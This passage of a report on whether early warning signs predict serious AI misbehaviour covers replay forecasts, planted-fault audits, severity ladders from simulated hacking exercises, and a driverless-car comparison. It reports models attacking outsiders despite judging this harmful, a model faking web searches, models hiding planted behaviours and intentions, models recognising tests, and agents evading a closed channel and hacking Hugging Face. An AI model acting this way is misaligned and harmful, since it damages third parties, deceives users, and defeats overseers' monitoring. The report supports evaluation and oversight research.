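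A second alarm with the same error rates, applied only to the runs that set off the first, would leave 81 real faults among about 2,600 flagged runs, or 3%. This assumes that the two alarms make independent mistakes, but a harmless run that sets off one will often set off the other. A single alarm would need a specificity of about 99.99% to be right half the time, and showing this would take more than 30,000 sound runs without a false alarm.

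### Forecasts checked after release

OpenAI has compared forecasts of misbehaviour with what happened after release. To make the forecasts, Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply, and had the unreleased model write a new one. They used AI graders to count how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or lying about using a tool, then ran the same graders on real traffic after release. The study covers four releases and about 1.3 million conversations.

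The older tests consist of prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. For the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered, and whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%). The older tests did so in 7 of 13 (54%), which is about chance. Three of the five cases where only the replay was right concern extremist content. The older test for it found no misbehaviour in any model, although the real rate rose about 18-fold after one release. With smaller changes included, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older tests in 16. This comparison is fairer, because a developer deciding on a release doesn't know in advance which rates will change a lot.

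The forecast rates correlated with the real ones at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that reflected this would correlate highly. A harder test is to beat a forecast that rates will stay the same as in the last model. For GPT-5.4, the replay did better than that forecast on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on the average score (p = 0.66). Among the kinds whose rates changed a lot, it did better on 8 of 11. Its worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.

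Williams and colleagues are unusually open about how they made the forecasts. They registered one set before GPT-5.4 came out and a revised set in April, after its release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They then found two errors in the figures they were comparing against, and correcting them made their method look worse. Readers can see all this only because the team registered its forecasts.

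They also repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, so that outsiders without access to company data could do the same. Predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. Their typical error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

These outcomes are all more common and milder than the harms that precursors are meant to predict, and Williams and colleagues note that a replay would probably miss much rarer outcomes.

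### Models with a fault that researchers planted

Researchers can also train a fault into a model and see whether investigators who don't know about it can find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. With an ordinary chat window, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. This rose to 58% with the best tool, which uses another model to write many pieces of text for the suspect model to continue.

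Ten guesses is generous, and the exercise can't measure false alarms because every model had a fault. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models in a test for sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. One team trained two models to sandbag and gave three harmless ones odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, another team had classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. With a further 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

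Five models are far too few to estimate error rates. Coin tosses would get at most one of five right about 19% of the time. But the second team wrongly flagged all three models that had no fault, which suggests a specificity of at most about 70%. Even at 95%, the example above gave 500 false alarms for every real one. The first team was trying to fool the second, so faults that arise by accident may be easier to find. But a model that reasons about how to avoid detection may be harder to catch than these were.

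Researchers can be certain of the outcome when they plant a fault, but not when they study incidents. However, planted faults don't show whether naturally occurring faults look similar, or how often natural faults lead to harm.

### Ladders of rising severity

Researchers can rank outcomes from common and mild to rare and severe, then check whether each stage predicts the next without waiting for a disaster. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe a scale of this kind, which they built at the UK's AI Security Institute after Mythos 5 attacked a real software project there. They put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how far each went against somebody outside the exercise, in five stages from looking into the outsider to trying to deliver malicious code.

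| Developer and series | Share of runs that reached the last stage, from older to newer model |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 0%, GPT-5.6 Sol: 7%, GPT-6 Astra: 32% |
| Anthropic, Opus | Opus 4.8: 8%, Opus 5: 1%, Opus 5.5: 0% |
| Anthropic, Mythos | Mythos 5: 60%, Mythos 5.1: 0.3% |

The model from the real incident ranked highest, but this isn't a successful forecast, because the researchers based the scenarios on that incident after it had happened. A random ranking would also have put that model first one time in eight.

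The mildest behaviour is a poor guide to the most serious. All eight models often looked into outsiders, including the two that never tried to deliver an attack. Of those two, Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly ran into practical obstacles or expected to. GPT-5.5's 0% rate could therefore rise if somebody removed the obstacles. Opus 4.8 ran out of memory for the conversation in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% rate may also be too low.

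The same investigation tested whether asking the model, a much easier signal to obtain, would predict its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the original incident with simulated tools, added information that the target was a real person, and either let the model continue or asked it whether an attack would harm anyone. Six of the seven models in the main comparison consistently answered that it would. Mythos 5 mostly gave that answer only once its notes contained about four such additions. All seven models except Opus 5.5 often attacked anyway. Since models that behaved very differently gave the same answer, the answer had almost no predictive value here. Mythos 5 went on attacking in 3 of 25 runs even when its notes included a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK".

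To turn a ladder into a forecast, researchers would measure the lower rungs in one set of scenarios, record a prediction for the upper rungs, then test it on new scenarios and new models. The top rung would still be a simulated attack rather than a disaster. But the test would show whether the conversion factor between rungs stays the same across models, and the table suggests that it may not.

### Automated driving

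Driverless cars are the best existing comparison because engineers can count both the surrogates and the crashes. An early surrogate was the disengagement, when a safety driver takes over from the software or the software hands back control. Companies testing in California reported their disengagements to the state for years, and people used the counts to rank the companies.

Disengagements, in which a driver takes over from a self-driving car, depend on the driver's caution as well as the car's mistakes. Suppose drivers at one company take over every 1,000 miles, and 1 in 500 takeovers prevents a crash, while drivers at another take over every 10,000 miles, and 1 in 50 prevents a crash. The takeover rates differ tenfold, but in both cases the software would have crashed once in 500,000 miles. A company can also lower its rate by staying on easy roads or telling drivers to wait longer before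 taking over. Cars with nobody at the wheel have no driver takeovers to count.

Crash counts have since become large enough to use instead, except for the worst crashes. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by June 2026. The table compares its crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, calculated from Waymo's published crash reductions.

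| Crashes with | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The two milder measures show similar reductions, but both understate the reduction in serious crashes, as the injury count did in March. If Waymo had the same ratio of serious to milder crashes as human drivers, it would have had about 10 serious crashes by now instead of 3.

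The conversion factor for human drivers probably stopped applying to Waymo because its mix of crashes was milder. Waymo cut crashes between vehicles at intersections, which tend to be more violent, by 96%, but front-to-rear crashes by only 48%. As a result, front-to-rear collisions made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes (88 of 183), compared with about 17% for human drivers, and intersection crashes made up 8%, compared with 39% for human drivers.

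Only the pooled record can show whether injury crashes predict serious ones. Between March and June, Waymo added about 50 million miles and 26 injury crashes, while its total of serious crashes stayed at 3. The conversion factor from human drivers would have predicted about 1.5 new serious crashes, and the one from Waymo's own record about 0.5. Seeing none is consistent with either prediction. Los Angeles had the smallest reduction in injury crashes of the five areas (65%) but no serious crashes, so injury counts could not have ranked the cities by serious crashes either.

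This comparison is possible for driverless cars because federal rules require companies to report crashes, police grade the injuries in their reports, miles driven measure exposure, and human drivers provide a benchmark. AI developers have none of these. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists linking test results to real-world harm as an unsolved problem, partly because the outcomes of real tasks are often hard to measure.

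### What breaks a valid signal

Models increasingly recognise tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. It classed at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each ordinary test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones, which is a strong argument for using replays.

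A newer model can appear safer than an older one just because it suspects tests more often. Suppose two models misbehave in 10% of runs when they don't suspect a test and never when they do. If the older model suspects a test 2% of the time, it will score 9.8%. If the newer one suspects a test 80% of the time, it will score 2%, although it is no safer in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues can't rule this out as an explanation for the fall in Anthropic's figures. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so far more often.

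Mythos 5 made the opposite error when it mistook a real target for a fake one. In its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra correctly called its tool results fabricated in 89% of the simulated exercises, and it might behave better if it thought the target was real. But Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its models' reasoning also treated the setting as simulated in 0.76% of real internal work. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the setting as simulated.

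Training against a signal can make it useless as a warning. In *AuditBench*, training the models not to confess sharply reduced confessions, but the hidden behaviours remained. On models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations, the stronger form of this training also removed most of the advantage of the best investigative tools. OpenAI has found that penalising a model for mentioning cheating in its written reasoning teaches it to hide the intention. A developer that wants to keep using written reasoning as a warning therefore has to search it without penalising what it finds. It could also keep some tests out of training and check whether results on them improve along with results on the others.

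Signals in the reasoning can fail even without such training. When a model continued the recreated attack, it considered harm to real people or systems in its reasoning in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. A monitor that looked for such thoughts would have missed the rest. Mythos 5 also often justified the attack in its reasoning with bad arguments that the target was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project's owner was not human, although many human programmers keep such files.

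A signal validated on one model can also fail on the next. Forecasting that a new model would misbehave at the same rate as the last one was hard to beat for ChatGPT's everyday misbehaviour, but it would have failed badly for simulated attacks, where the rate fell from 60% to 0.3% in one Anthropic series and rose from 0% to 32% over three OpenAI models. New models can also misbehave in ways that nobody was tracking, as when calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that their replay would have revealed it before release, but they showed this only afterwards and for one fairly common behaviour.

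### Acting before the evidence is in

The strongest argument for acting on unvalidated signals is that validation needs incidents. By the arithmetic above, 20 candidate signals and 12 models would need about four serious incidents, and nobody should wait for that many to learn which signals to act on. The Hugging Face attack shows what can happen in the meantime. Agents were already leaving each other unauthorised messages in May. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, to ask as a customer whether its data was affected. An internal alert about unusual activity came on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible.

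Some precursors also don't need to be validated as predictors, because they are faults themselves. For example, if an agent switches off its monitor, it makes sense to restore the monitor whether or not such events predict more serious misbehaviour.

False alarms are the first argument against acting on a precursor signal. If an alarm is right 0.2% of the time, people soon stop taking it seriously, and a team that investigates 50,000 alarms has less time for other work. Acting can also do harm, as the heart drugs did, or remove the signal without fixing the fault, as when OpenAI closed its agents' message board and they found another way out. Delaying a model that would have been safe also deprives people of its use.

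Much of the disagreement is about the conversion factor. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the faults behind that alarm would cause a billion dollars of damage if nobody intervened. Each alarm then represents an expected loss of about $1,800, which justifies a few hours of work but not a halt to training. If the figure were 1 in 10, the expected loss would be about $180,000. Since nobody knows the figure, cheap and reversible responses, such as saving the logs or isolating the agent, are easier to defend than expensive ones.

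An unvalidated signal gives better grounds for caution than for reassurance. Investigating a false warning wastes some time, but releasing a dangerous model because a poor test found nothing could do far more harm. Several of the failures above, such as a model recognising the test or being trained against the signal, make a model look safer than it is.

Acting on every warning also prevents developers from learning what would have happened otherwise. They can partly avoid this by stopping the real run and continuing a copy in a sealed simulation, as Järviniemi and colleagues did with the Mythos 5 attack. Doing this many times from many different alarms would give an estimate of how often each kind of warning leads to something worse, as long as the model does not notice that it is in a simulation.
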